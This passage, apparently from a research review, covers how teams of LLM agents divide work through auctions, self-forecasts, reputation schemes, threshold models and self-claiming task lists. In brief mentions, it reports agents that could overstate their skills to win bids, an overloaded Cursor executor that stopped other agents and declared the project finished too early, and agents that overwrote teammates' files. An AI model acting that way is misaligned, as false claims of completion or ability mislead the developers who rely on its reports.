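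The best possible assignments averaged 13.93 steps. GPT-4.1 agents came close, at 15.12, when their prompts included a table of the distance from every agent to every goal. Without the table, they took 17.67 steps, about the same as a greedy rule that sent each agent in turn to the nearest free goal (17.93). Random assignment took 20.54. Agents built on LLaVA, a model that handles images and text, took 27.98, partly because they kept switching goals.

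GPT-4.1 divided the goals well when it was given the distance table, which amounts to a set of finished cost estimates. When it had to work out the distances from the grid, its advantage over the greedy rule nearly vanished. This was an easy case, because every agent could see the whole grid and each distance had a single right answer.

A coding agent has to forecast its own success on each bug, because nobody can tell it in advance how well it will do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of success before each attempt. All of the models overestimated themselves, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

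The forecasts are less informative on longer jobs. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes across several files of real software. Before estimating its chance of success, a model could read the code but not run or edit it. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 99%, but it succeeded 22% of the time.

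Uniform exaggeration can be harmless, so it matters more whether the estimates are higher for the tasks that succeed. One measure of this is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. Gemini scored 0.53, GPT-5.2-Codex 0.62 and Claude Opus 4.5 0.64. With only 100 tasks, even the two higher scores are barely distinguishable from chance. Consulting several models didn't help either. All three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and 13% of those shared predictions were right.

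An auction also has to compare bidders on the same task, which is harder than knowing which tasks are difficult. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) shows the difference with two small Qwen2.5 models doing simulated household chores. The untrained models' confidence during the opening steps scored about 0.83 on the same measure across different chores, but their confidence at the first step scored 0.53 and 0.40 across repeated attempts at one chore. Such confidence could help a team decide which chores to skip, but not which of several identical copies of a model to assign to a chore that must be done.

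### Confidence wins the work

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) is the most direct test of language models as bidders. It asked six models to forecast their success and token use on 93 software tasks, then compared the forecasts with actual runs. It also turned each forecast into a bid in a simulated auction.

| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens | Auctions won |
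|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

In each auction, a single model faced a random price between $0 and $1. If its bid was low enough, it got the task at that price, so it had nothing to gain by misstating its costs. Its bid was the price at which it expected to break even, given a $2 penalty for failure:

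bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

Here p is the model's stated chance of success. Leaving out the token cost, a p of 93% gives a bid of about $0.15, while 63% gives about $1.16, which is more than the highest price on offer. Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of the tasks, yet Gemini won nearly 85% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 about 5%. The work still went to the more confident model, even though the auction removed the incentive to lie. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may estimate their chances of success more accurately, but someone would have to check that before relying on their bids.

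Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live market in which the six models bid for 50 tasks. The market solved 29, while GPT-5.2 alone solved 24. When they ran the same market again, it solved 23, while a central router that assigned the tasks in a single call to GPT-5.2-pro solved 27. The two runs of the market differed by six tasks, so the trial is too small to rank the methods. Fradkin and Krishnan think the first run beat GPT-5.2 mostly because the market had a variety of models, and they attribute the second run's poor result mainly to Gemini's aggressive bidding.

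Bidding also uses resources. The first live market consumed 5.82 million tokens, compared with 4.37 million for GPT-5.2 alone, because several models inspected each task before it was assigned and some tasks took a second attempt. In *Diagon* (2026), a testbed for labour markets among AI agents, contracts for single tasks weren't worth arranging, so agents trade in batches of ten similar tasks. For a developer with twenty small, varied bugs, an auction may use more resources than it saves.

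In COALESCE, a market without bids, an agent compares the cost of doing a subtask itself with contractors' listed prices. Bhatt and colleagues report average savings of 41.8% in simulations. In a test on 240 tasks, with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the contractors, the reported saving was 20.3% when the agent picked a contractor at random a tenth of the time. It was 1.9% in a smaller run without random picks.

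I would put little weight on these figures, since the costs don't fit them.

 

A task done locally cost $0.00002, while the cheapest contractor charged $0.80, so outsourcing a single task would have cost more than doing all 240 locally.

### Correcting the bids

If models can't judge themselves, someone else can adjust their bids using past results. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) tested this with pairs of models. In most of the tests, a planner splits a question into steps, and each model states its confidence for each step. A model's bid is its confidence minus a small charge for cost, and the highest bidder gets the step. Before the auction, a calibrator can replace the stated confidence with the actual success rate at that level of confidence on similar public test questions. The table gives scores in per cent.

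| Benchmark | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions on papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

The auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks when it used raw confidence, and better on all five when it used corrected confidence. However, the gain on SciCode was negligible, and AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by more than three points. The largest gain was on SPIQA, where Grok was better at finding the relevant material and Qwen was better at reasoning about it.

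Correcting a model's average confidence helps much less. Fradkin and Krishnan showed each model a summary of its past success and overconfidence before it forecast its chance of success. The average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true rate of 79.0%, but average profit in the simulated auctions fell from 8.5 cents a task to 8.2. The models estimated their overall success rate more accurately but still could not predict which tasks they would fail.

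A platform can go further and do the estimating itself. *IEMAS* (2026) describes a double auction between clients and LLM agents in which the platform predicts each agent's cost, speed and performance before bidding starts. The agents then have less opportunity to distort the result, by mistake or on purpose. But the allocation now depends on a central party's predictions, which is part of what a decentralized team was supposed to avoid.

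Reputation schemes try to keep the correction decentralized, by letting every agent's record follow it from task to task. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Runtime Collaboration for Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems*, include one in a method by which each agent decides where to pass a task next. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, store the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can quietly alter. Their scheme scores each bidder as follows:

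score = λ₁ × skill match + λ₂ × reputation − λ₃ × current workload

The λs are weights. After each task, the agent's new reputation is a weighted average of its old reputation and its score for quality and promptness, so a bad result counts against it less with each later task. In a simulation with 20 agents and five new tasks in each of 50 rounds, the success rate rose from 80% to 94%.

This result is weak evidence of how language models would perform. The agents had access to GPT-4, but a formula in the simulator determined whether each task succeeded. The formula used the agent's skill match and workload, which are two of the three things the scheme scores. The simulator also had no separate figure for an agent's true ability, so it couldn't test whether the scheme catches an agent that claims skills it lacks. Reputations hardly changed either, all starting at 0.5 and finishing between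 0.43 and 0.56.

Qi and colleagues argue that agents have no reason to overstate their skills, because the scheme penalizes a mismatch between an agent's skills and the task. But the scheme takes those skills from a profile that the agent itself declares at the start, so overstating them makes the mismatch look smaller and the agent more likely to win. Only later results can correct the profile, so honesty depends on how reliably someone checks the work.

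In principle, a track record can correct for both lies and mistakes, because it shows what an agent has done rather than what it reports. If B had a history of delivering 1 on tasks like task 2, the team could discount its bid of 12. But B would first have to fail at a few similar tasks. Such histories are less dependable for agents built on language models than for robots. A developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the agent then bids with the old model's record. An agent with a bad record can also return under a new name, unless the scheme makes new identities hard to obtain.

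## Can a division of labour be predicted when agents never negotiate it?

Agents that never bid or bargain give an observer much less information than an auction does, and roboticists have disagreed about how predictable the agents' division of labour is.

### The dispute in robotics

Gerkey and Matarić limited their taxonomy to robots that cooperate intentionally because of their doubts about predicting emergent systems. They accepted that emergent methods can work, since robots had pushed boxes together both with and without explicit coordination. But they thought robots that cooperate intentionally usually suited real-world tasks better, partly because they expected people to find such robots easier to work with. According to *Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, the web page of Gerkey's project, a skilfully built emergent system can be extremely effective, but only for one specific problem.

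Gerkey and Matarić also knew that prediction could succeed, because Kristina Lerman and Aram Galstyan had published a mathematical model that accurately described groups of physical robots pulling sticks and foraging. But Gerkey and Matarić objected that such models describe a system without guiding its design and are inadequate for complex tasks or precise control.

Two years later, in *Analysis of Dynamic Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, Lerman, Jones and colleagues (2006) modelled robots that divide themselves between two tasks using only what they observe nearby. Matarić also co-authored this paper, so the two positions may be closer than they sound. Lerman and colleagues agree that emergent systems are hard to analyse. They set out to predict the average number of robots on each task, a much more modest aim than predicting exact behaviour.

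### Thresholds

The best-known model of unnegotiated work comes from the study of insects. In 1996, Eric Bonabeau, Guy Theraulaz and Jean-Louis Deneubourg proposed that each task in a colony gives off a stimulus, such as the hunger of the larvae, and that each worker has its own threshold for responding. The same three researchers restate the rule in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies* (Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, 1998). A worker takes up a task with probability

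P = s² / (s² + θ²)

where s is the strength of the stimulus and θ is the worker's threshold. At a stimulus of 5, a worker with a threshold of 2 has a probability of 25/29, or 0.86, and a worker with a threshold of 10 has a probability of 25/125, or 0.20. If nobody does the task and the stimulus climbs to 20, the second worker's probability rises to 0.80.

Work on a task reduces its stimulus. Suppose the stimulus grows by δ in each time step and falls by α times the share of the colony working on the task. If the colony can keep up with the demand, the stimulus settles where the two effects cancel out:

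share working = δ / α

The thresholds don't appear in this formula. They influence which workers do the task, but the demand and the workers' efficiency determine how many are doing it on average.

Theraulaz and colleagues simulated five identical workers and two tasks, with δ = 1 and α = 3 for both tasks. In their version, a worker's threshold for a task falls while the worker does that task and rises otherwise. Small random differences in what the workers encountered turned three of them into specialists in task 1 and two into specialists in task 2. The formula predicts that each task will take up a third of the colony's time. The two specialists in task 2 spent about 80% of their time on it and the other three about 5%, an average of 35%. Someone who knew δ and α could have predicted this average without knowing which workers would specialize in task 2.

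Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, tracked 120 colonies of clonal raider ants. If ants differed only in their thresholds, colonies made up of different kinds of ant would be equally active on average, but they weren't. For example, colonies of young ants spent more time at the nest than colonies of old ants. The model could account for all the observed patterns only when workers differed in efficiency and larvae differed in the demands they make. These are differences in α and δ in the formula above, so an observer has to measure both before predicting a head count.

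### From individual choices to a head count

A rate equation predicts a group's behaviour from the choices of its individual agents. It sets the change in the number of agents on a task equal to the number that join minus the number that leave.

Suppose 100 agents are each working on one of two tasks. In every time step, an agent on task 1 has a 0.02 chance of leaving for task 2, and an agent on task 2 has a 0.03 chance of leaving for task 1. If N₁ agents are on task 1, the expected change in one step is

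ΔN₁ = 0.03 × (100 − N₁) − 0.02 × N₁

The change is zero when N₁ is 60, because an average of 1.2 agents then move in each direction. When N₁ is above 60, more agents leave task 1 than join it on average, and when it is below 60, more join than leave, so N₁ tends to return to 60. If all 100 agents start on task 1, the expected value of N₁ is about 74 after 20 steps and 62 after 60 steps.

The number of agents on task 1 fluctuates around this average. If the agents switch independently, then in the long run each is on task 1 with probability 0.6, and the number on task 1 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. Between 50 and 70 agents will be on task 1 about 97% of the time.

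Nobody can predict which 60 agents will be on task 1. An agent on task 1 now has an 84% chance of being on it ten steps later, though it may have left and come back. After 100 steps, the chance is 60%, the same as for any other agent. The forecast of about 60 therefore stays accurate even after a list of who is doing what has gone out of date.

The head count is enough for a manager who only needs both tasks staffed, but it doesn't help decide which agents should have access to what, because all 100 will probably work on both tasks over time.

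### Twenty robots and fifty pucks

Lerman and colleagues tested their model in a realistic simulator with 20 robots and 50 pucks, some red and some green. Each robot collected one colour at a time and couldn't send messages to the others. Whenever a robot picked up a puck, another of the same colour appeared elsewhere, so the mix stayed constant until the experimenters changed it.

Every ten seconds or so, a robot recorded the pucks in view and reconsidered its colour. It remembered only the last 10, 50 or 100 pucks, depending on the experiment. A robot collecting green pucks switched to red with a probability equal to the share of red pucks in its memory, and a robot collecting red pucks switched to green in the same way. If p is the share of robots collecting red and m is the average remembered share of red pucks, the rate equation is

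dp/dt = ε(1 − p)m − εp(1 − m) = ε(m − p)

Here ε is the rate at which robots make decisions, 0.1 per second. The first term represents robots switching to red and the second represents robots switching to green. The share of red robots therefore moves towards the remembered share of red pucks.

All the robots began by collecting red pucks, although only 30% of the pucks were red. The experimenters raised the share of red pucks to 80% after 500 seconds and cut it to 50% after 1,000. The simulation results, averaged over ten runs, closely followed the model's predicted curves. Lerman and colleagues took the model's parameters from measurements such as the robots' speed and field of view, rather than tuning them to fit the results. The model also correctly predicted that robots with longer memories would adapt more slowly. At about two pucks per observation, a robot took around 500 seconds to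 refresh a memory of 100 pucks.

The model also predicts how much the number of red robots varies around its average, and this prediction matched the simulations. Lerman and colleagues used the measured average shares for this comparison, so it tests only the predicted spread. The measured average shares of red robots were 28%, 47% and 70% when 30%, 50% and 80% of the pucks were red. The last is ten points too low, or two robots out of 20.

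In a second experiment, the robots also noted which colour nearby robots were collecting. In one version, a robot switched to red only if red was more common among the pucks it remembered than among the robots it remembered. With long memories, the number of red robots overshot its target and oscillated before settling, because the robots were reacting to outdated observations of one another. The model reproduced the oscillations, but only after Lerman and colleagues adjusted its memory lengths to 2, 8 and 16 observations, for robots that remembered 10, 50 and 100 objects. The robots saw about two objects per observation, which explains part of the difference, and Lerman and colleagues suggest that overlapping views may explain the rest. This fit is weaker evidence than the first because it required adjusting the model's memory lengths.

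These results partly answer the objection that such models don't guide design. A designer can use the equations to choose a memory length, or to decide between a switching rule that reacts quickly and one that oscillates less. But the experiments involved only two simple tasks that any robot could do, and the goal was only to have the right proportion of robots on each. Gerkey and Matarić's doubts about complex tasks and precise control remain unanswered. Lerman and colleagues acknowledge that their model describes the average of many runs rather than any single run.

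### Do the conditions hold for language models?

Averages like these are easiest to predict when many similar agents follow fixed rules, have short memories, and make choices that are only weakly correlated. Teams of LLM agents meet some of these conditions better than others.

Many LLM teams are too small for chance to average out. With five agents and the switching rates used above, the expected number on task 1 is three, but there is an 8% chance that all five will be there and none on task 2. A developer who runs this team on a thousand similar jobs can predict the average well, but not whether a particular job will leave task 2 unattended. The size at which a group becomes predictable also varies. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied agents that had to agree on one of two words. Depending on the model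 and the words, the group size needed for the same word to win every time ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

Copies of one language model are similar in a way that ants and physical robots can't be, since even robots with the same controller differ slightly in their hardware. But a developer can't measure one copy in isolation and assume that the result holds everywhere. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026), agents decided whether to share a post. An agent almost never shared it when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but was far more likely to when 20 of its 100 contacts had, even though the model and the fraction were the same. A developer who wants to know how often agents leave a task therefore has to measure this in the situations the agents will face.

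The rules may also change during a job. The puck robots' controller stayed the same throughout a run, but an LLM agent may be able to edit its own instructions or write notes that change what the others do. If a note raises the rate at which agents leave task 1 from 0.02 to 0.03, the expected number there falls from 60 to 50. Small changes in wording can also matter. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) reports that when researchers deleted the role instructions from a team's prompts, all the agents began giving their own final answers.

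An observer can still predict a division of labour when agents' rules change, if the changes follow a known pattern, as they do in the simulated colonies whose thresholds shift with practice. But the observer also needs to know the colony's history. Theraulaz and colleagues removed the 50 specialists in task 1 from a simulated colony of 100 and later put them back. If the specialists had been away for more than about 3,700 time steps, the workers that had replaced them tended to keep the job after the specialists returned. The colony could therefore end up with a different division of labour even though demand for each task had not changed. There is no obvious equation for how an agent's rules will change if it can rewrite its instructions in any words.

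A long memory is easy to model when an agent's choice depends only on a simple summary of it. A robot that remembers 100 pucks bases its choice on one number, the share that were red. Flint and colleagues could write a rate equation for language models because each agent remembered only a fixed number of recent exchanges, which let them measure the model's choice for every possible memory. If two agents each say one of two words in an exchange, five exchanges can produce 1,024 different memories and ten can produce more than a million. A coding agent may read thousands of words of messages, code and test results, so nobody can measure its response to every possible history.

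A developer might still be able to predict the division of labour from a few facts, such as how many tasks are open and how many agents are on each. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, fitted a simple model to groups of LLM agents that exchanged opinions and saw only the latest messages. The model predicted how common each type of group outcome was to within about three to five percentage points on average, but it misjudged how often individual agents changed their minds. The developer would have to test whether such a simple model would work for agents that read their whole history.

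Independence is probably the condition that copies of one model are most likely to break. Identical agents can still make independent choices. The puck robots, for example, shared a controller but mostly saw different pucks. But LLM agents that share a base model and read the same task list may all reach the same conclusion at the same time. *Theory of Scene* (2026) calls this a "symmetry trap", and its remedy is to give each agent a public role that determines which part of the work it takes.

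Even a weak correlation makes a head count much less certain. If N agents are each on task 1 with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the standard deviation of the number on task 1 is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

For the 100 agents, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 5 to 16. The average is still 60, but finding 40 or 80 agents on task 1 would not be surprising. Adding agents hardly helps, because at this correlation the standard deviation never falls below 15% of the team size. If the correlation were perfect, all 100 agents would be on task 1 in 60% of cases and none in the rest, so the number on task 1 would never equal its average of 60.

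Agents can also make the count vary less than it would by chance if each one avoids tasks that others have already taken. But this requires current information. An LLM agent may read the task list, spend several minutes deciding, and then act after the list has changed. A team of such agents could overshoot, as the robots did when they relied on old observations of one another.

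## How do teams of language models divide work among themselves?

How well a team of LLM agents divides its work depends heavily on the information available to each agent when it chooses a task and on what happens when two agents choose the same one.

### What an agent sees when it chooses

Developers have mainly tried four mechanisms, which they often combine.

| Mechanism | What an agent sees when it chooses | If two agents choose the same work |
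|---|---|---|
| Claiming from a shared list | The open tasks, and usually who has taken the others | The first claim wins |
| Acting in turn | The finished work of every agent before it | The later agent can notice the overlap and do something else |
| Announcing intentions | What the others plan to do | Either agent may change its plan, but neither has to |
| Editing a shared task graph | Which subtasks are ready to start | A program accepts one claim |

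Shared task lists are common in coding tools. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental team feature in which a lead agent creates the tasks. When an agent finishes one, it can take the next free task whose prerequisites are complete. A lock that only one agent can hold at a time stops two agents from claiming the same task simultaneously.

A list can show more than tasks and owners. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeLM, a coding team with no main agent. Its agents can see which of their peers are still running, and they read their peers' short entries about established facts and failed approaches.

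When agents act in turn, the developer usually fixes the order. Agents can instead compete for each turn. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains teams of agents to bid for it.

Agents can announce their abilities as well as their plans. In *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a team of robots controlled by language models starts without a leader. The robots describe their abilities to one another, bid for leadership and vote. The elected leader then proposes who should do what.

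*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* presents LATTE, a partly centralized system in which agents keep a graph of subtasks and their dependencies and change it as they work. One agent is the Lead and the rest are Workers. A Worker can propose a subtask it has discovered, claim one that is ready to start, and mark its own as finished. Only the Lead can assign a subtask to another agent, take one back from a stalled Worker, force one to close, or order a check. The Lead sees the whole graph but not the details of the Workers' work, while a Worker working on a subtask sees that subtask and the ones directly before it.

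### A fixed order with free roles

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared several of these mechanisms across more than 20,000 task runs and eight language models. In the Coordinator protocol, one agent reads the task and assigns roles to the others, which then work in parallel. In the Sequential protocol, agents act one at a time in a fixed order, and each chooses its own role or sits the task out. In the Broadcast protocol, all the agents announce their intended roles at once, then all make their final choices at once. In the Shared protocol, which is the most autonomous, all the agents choose independently and at the same time.

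| Protocol | What an agent sees before choosing a role | Quality in the pilot | Quality in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Nothing, because one agent assigns the roles | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | The roles that the others intend to take | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

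A separate language model marked each result from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the sum of the four marks divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1. The pilot used eight GPT-4.1-mini agents on the two hardest of four task levels. The later test used sixteen Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on the second-hardest level, which has tasks such as planning an organization's move to a new security system.

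In the later test, Sequential beat Coordinator by about 1.7 marks out of 16. It also won with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 to 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 to 0.713). Dochkina attributes the Shared teams' poor result to duplicated roles, since agents that choose at the same time can't see what the others are taking on. On this account, finished work is the best guide for an agent, because announced intentions may change, past roles may not suit the present task, and a coordinator's plan depends on one agent's judgement.

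However, Sequential agents both choose their own roles and read the work of everyone before them, so comparing Sequential with Coordinator does not separate the two effects. The sixteenth agent can correct and extend fifteen earlier contributions, which might raise the quality even if a coordinator had assigned every role. Measuring the effect of free role choice would require comparing chosen and assigned roles within the same fixed order.

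The agents seldom settled into lasting roles. Dochkina counted 5,006 different role names from teams of eight, so knowing what an agent did on one task does little to predict the role name it will choose on the next. The work itself probably varied less than the count suggests, because a "security analyst" and a "security reviewer" may do the same thing. Teams of 64 produced nearly the same number of names, 5,010, so it is hard to tell what the number depends on.

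Some agents declined to take part. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 0.8%. In one comparison, 60 agents contributed nothing under each of the two main protocols. Under Sequential, 38 of the 60 chose to withdraw, whereas under Coordinator, the coordinator excluded all 60. Abstaining saves effort when an agent has nothing to add, but Dochkina reports that weaker models abstain too often and leave parts of a task undone. However, GLM-5 hardly abstained, although it is a weaker model than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

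Freedom to choose roles did not help every model. In a further test with teams of eight, Claude scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. Dochkina concludes that models below some capability threshold need a rigid structure. Two models are weak evidence for a threshold, and GLM-5 did well when it chose its own roles under the Sequential protocol. A weaker model may be able to organize itself if it can read finished work first.

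The experiment included teams of 4 to 256 agents, but the results for the largest teams come from the easiest tasks, which involve a single field and no dependencies. With GPT-4.1-mini, teams of 64, 96, 128 and 256 agents all scored between 0.958 and 0.967, with no statistically significant difference. About 45% of the agents in the largest teams were idle, and a team of 256 cost 4.6 times as much as a team of 64. The head-to-head results for the four protocols come from teams of 8 and 16, so they don't establish that a fixed order would suit 256 agents. A fixed order would also be very slow at that size, because the last agent would have to wait for 255 others.

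Dochkina generated all the tasks artificially and used language models to judge the results. Nobody carried out the plans to see whether they worked. The judges may prefer longer answers, as Dochkina acknowledges, and a protocol that lets agents build on earlier work could easily produce longer ones.

### Agents that claim their own coding tasks

Computer code is easier to check because it either passes a test or fails. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents 20 Python functions to write, each in its own file. Each team used a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Nearly all the functions were independent in some versions of the task, while in others as many as 16 formed a chain of dependencies.

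In Experiment 2, the agents claimed the functions themselves. At the start of each round, every agent saw the full list, with the status and owner of each task, and then all the agents responded at the same time. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared these teams with teams from a companion experiment, in which a program assigned every task in advance and gave each chain to a single agent.

| Median result | Agents claimed tasks | Program assigned tasks |
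|---|---|---|
| Speedup over a single agent | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| Failed tests | 19 | 4 |
| Delay from the slowest agent in a round | 1.42 seconds | 2.64 seconds |

A speedup below 1 means the team took longer than one agent working alone. The self-claiming teams sent more messages and had more rounds in which they completed nothing. One agent reported in 13 consecutive rounds that it was still waiting for the same task. Agents also edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' files, and wrote functions before their dependencies were ready.

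The agents saw the list but still made duplicate claims. In the first round of one run, all three agents claimed the same function for formatting numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three, so their versions were incompatible.

Self-claiming did reduce the delays that slow agents cause. When a program has assigned all the tasks, a slow agent's tasks have to wait for it, but when agents claim tasks themselves, a faster agent can take any that nobody has started. In these teams, this saved less time than the agents lost to conflicts and messages.

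The speedup figure for self-claiming teams may even be too favourable. Mieczkowski and colleagues discarded and retried runs that reached the limit on rounds, and all 91 retries were in the self-claiming condition. But the comparison was also demanding, because the program knew every task and dependency beforehand, whereas an LLM orchestrator might have misjudged them. The experiment is good evidence that agents claiming tasks simultaneously do worse than agents following a sound advance plan, but a team that has to discover its tasks as it works can't have such a plan.

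### Why both studies can be right

Dochkina found that teams did better when agents acted in a fixed order and chose their own roles than when an LLM coordinated them. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams did better when a program assigned tasks in advance than when agents claimed tasks simultaneously. Neither study tested the method that did better in the other, so the two results don't contradict each other.

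In both studies, teams did badly when agents couldn't see what the others were about to claim. This was true of Mieczkowski and colleagues' agents, even though they had an accurate list at the start of each round, and of Dochkina's Shared and Broadcast teams. Dochkina's successful Sequential teams avoided the problem because only one agent chose at a time.

The studies also measured different things. Sequential agents save no time through parallel work, so by Mieczkowski and colleagues' measure the team might well have been slower than a single agent. Dochkina's quality scores don't account for time. Duplicate work also does more damage in code, where two agents can rewrite the same file and one can destroy the other's work. Two agents who both write the security section of a plan just make the plan repetitive.

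Mao and colleagues' experiments with DeLM suggest that letting agents claim their own tasks can work if the agents have better information and can't easily overwrite one another's work. DeLM's agents claim tasks whenever they are ready rather than in rounds, and the first to claim a task gets it. Each agent works in its own copy of the project and produces its own complete solution. An agent can import a peer's files, but the system blocks any import that would overwrite local changes the system can't account for.

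On ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents' work at a computer's command line, two DeLM agents worked 1.54 times as fast as a single agent with GPT-6 Astra and 2.02 times as fast with Claude Opus 5.5. When Mao and colleagues hid who owned each task and which agents were still running, two agents were slower than one, at 0.87 and 0.82 times its speed. Without this information, the agents tended to take on overlapping work and discover the duplication only after both had spent time on it.

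With this information, the agents could correct an overlap early. In one run, two agents designing an optical device began adjusting the same five measurements. One of them saw the other's claim, stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design.

This experiment used different models and tasks from Mieczkowski and colleagues, so the similarity of 0.82 and 0.87 to their 0.88 may be a coincidence. But within DeLM, the same two agents were faster or slower than one depending on what they could see. A developer therefore can't predict how well a team will do only from knowing that its agents choose their own tasks.

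### A compiler and a browser

Two companies have tried self-organizing teams on much larger jobs. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at Anthropic in which sixteen agents wrote a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. The agents had no orchestrator and could not message one another. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system, which merges everyone's changes to the code, forced the second to pick another. Agents usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.

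Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three types of processor. But the code it generated was inefficient, and late in the project, new features frequently broke old ones.

The division of labour worked well while the test suite had many separate failures, because each agent could pick a different one. It broke down when the agents had to compile the Linux kernel, which was one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Claiming tasks can prevent this duplication only if the job can be split into separate tasks.

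Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. The agents then ran into different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again. Carlini also gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. The agents ran without an orchestrator, but a person reorganized the job when they got stuck.

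Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, started with a similar design and abandoned it. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a flat team whose agents coordinated through a single shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, using a lock to prevent clashes. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

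Cursor then dropped the locks. Agents could read the file freely, but the system rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since that agent last read it. The new system was simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for solving a hard problem or getting a whole feature to work, and the team could work for long periods without making progress.

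The kind of lock may explain part of the difference between the two projects. Each of Carlini's agents locked one task, so agents clashed only when they chose the same task. Cursor's agents all needed the same file, even when their tasks were unrelated. Carlini's tests also produced a stream of small, concrete problems for most of the project, so agents could usually make progress by choosing the next obvious one. These explanations are tentative because the two companies used different models and neither ran a controlled comparison.

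In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes how Cursor repeatedly replaced its system for dividing work among agents. In the first replacement, a planner wrote a plan, an executor was responsible for carrying it out, workers did the tasks, and a judge decided whether to continue. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker held up the team, and the plan couldn't adapt to new discoveries. Cursor then combined planning and supervision in a single executor. With so many duties, the executor began to stop other agents, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished too early.

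In the final design, a root planner divides the job and can hand parts of it to subplanners, which can divide them further. Planners write no code. Each worker picks up a task, works on its own copy of the code and sends the planner a report that includes any concerns. Workers don't communicate with one another and have no information about the wider project. The system spent a week writing code for a web browser and, at its peak, made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour.

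In this design, Cursor centralized the creation of tasks but didn't return to assigning each one. Workers take tasks themselves, and the root planner isn't told which worker has taken a task, or whether any has. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it.

### When messages fail

Coding agents on one machine can usually reach a shared file, but robots may lose contact with one another or lose team members. Ullah and colleagues simulated this problem with four defenders that had to keep two or four intruders out of an area for 40 seconds. The main study covered 900 episodes and five network conditions, and the low-cost model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made the decisions for all the agents.

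In the four conditions without false reports, at least one intruder got through in 15% of episodes for the auction team, 32% for the commander team and 29% for the independent team, in which each agent took the task it rated highest. On a perfect network, the independent team had two or more defenders on the same task in 68% of checks, while the auction team never did.

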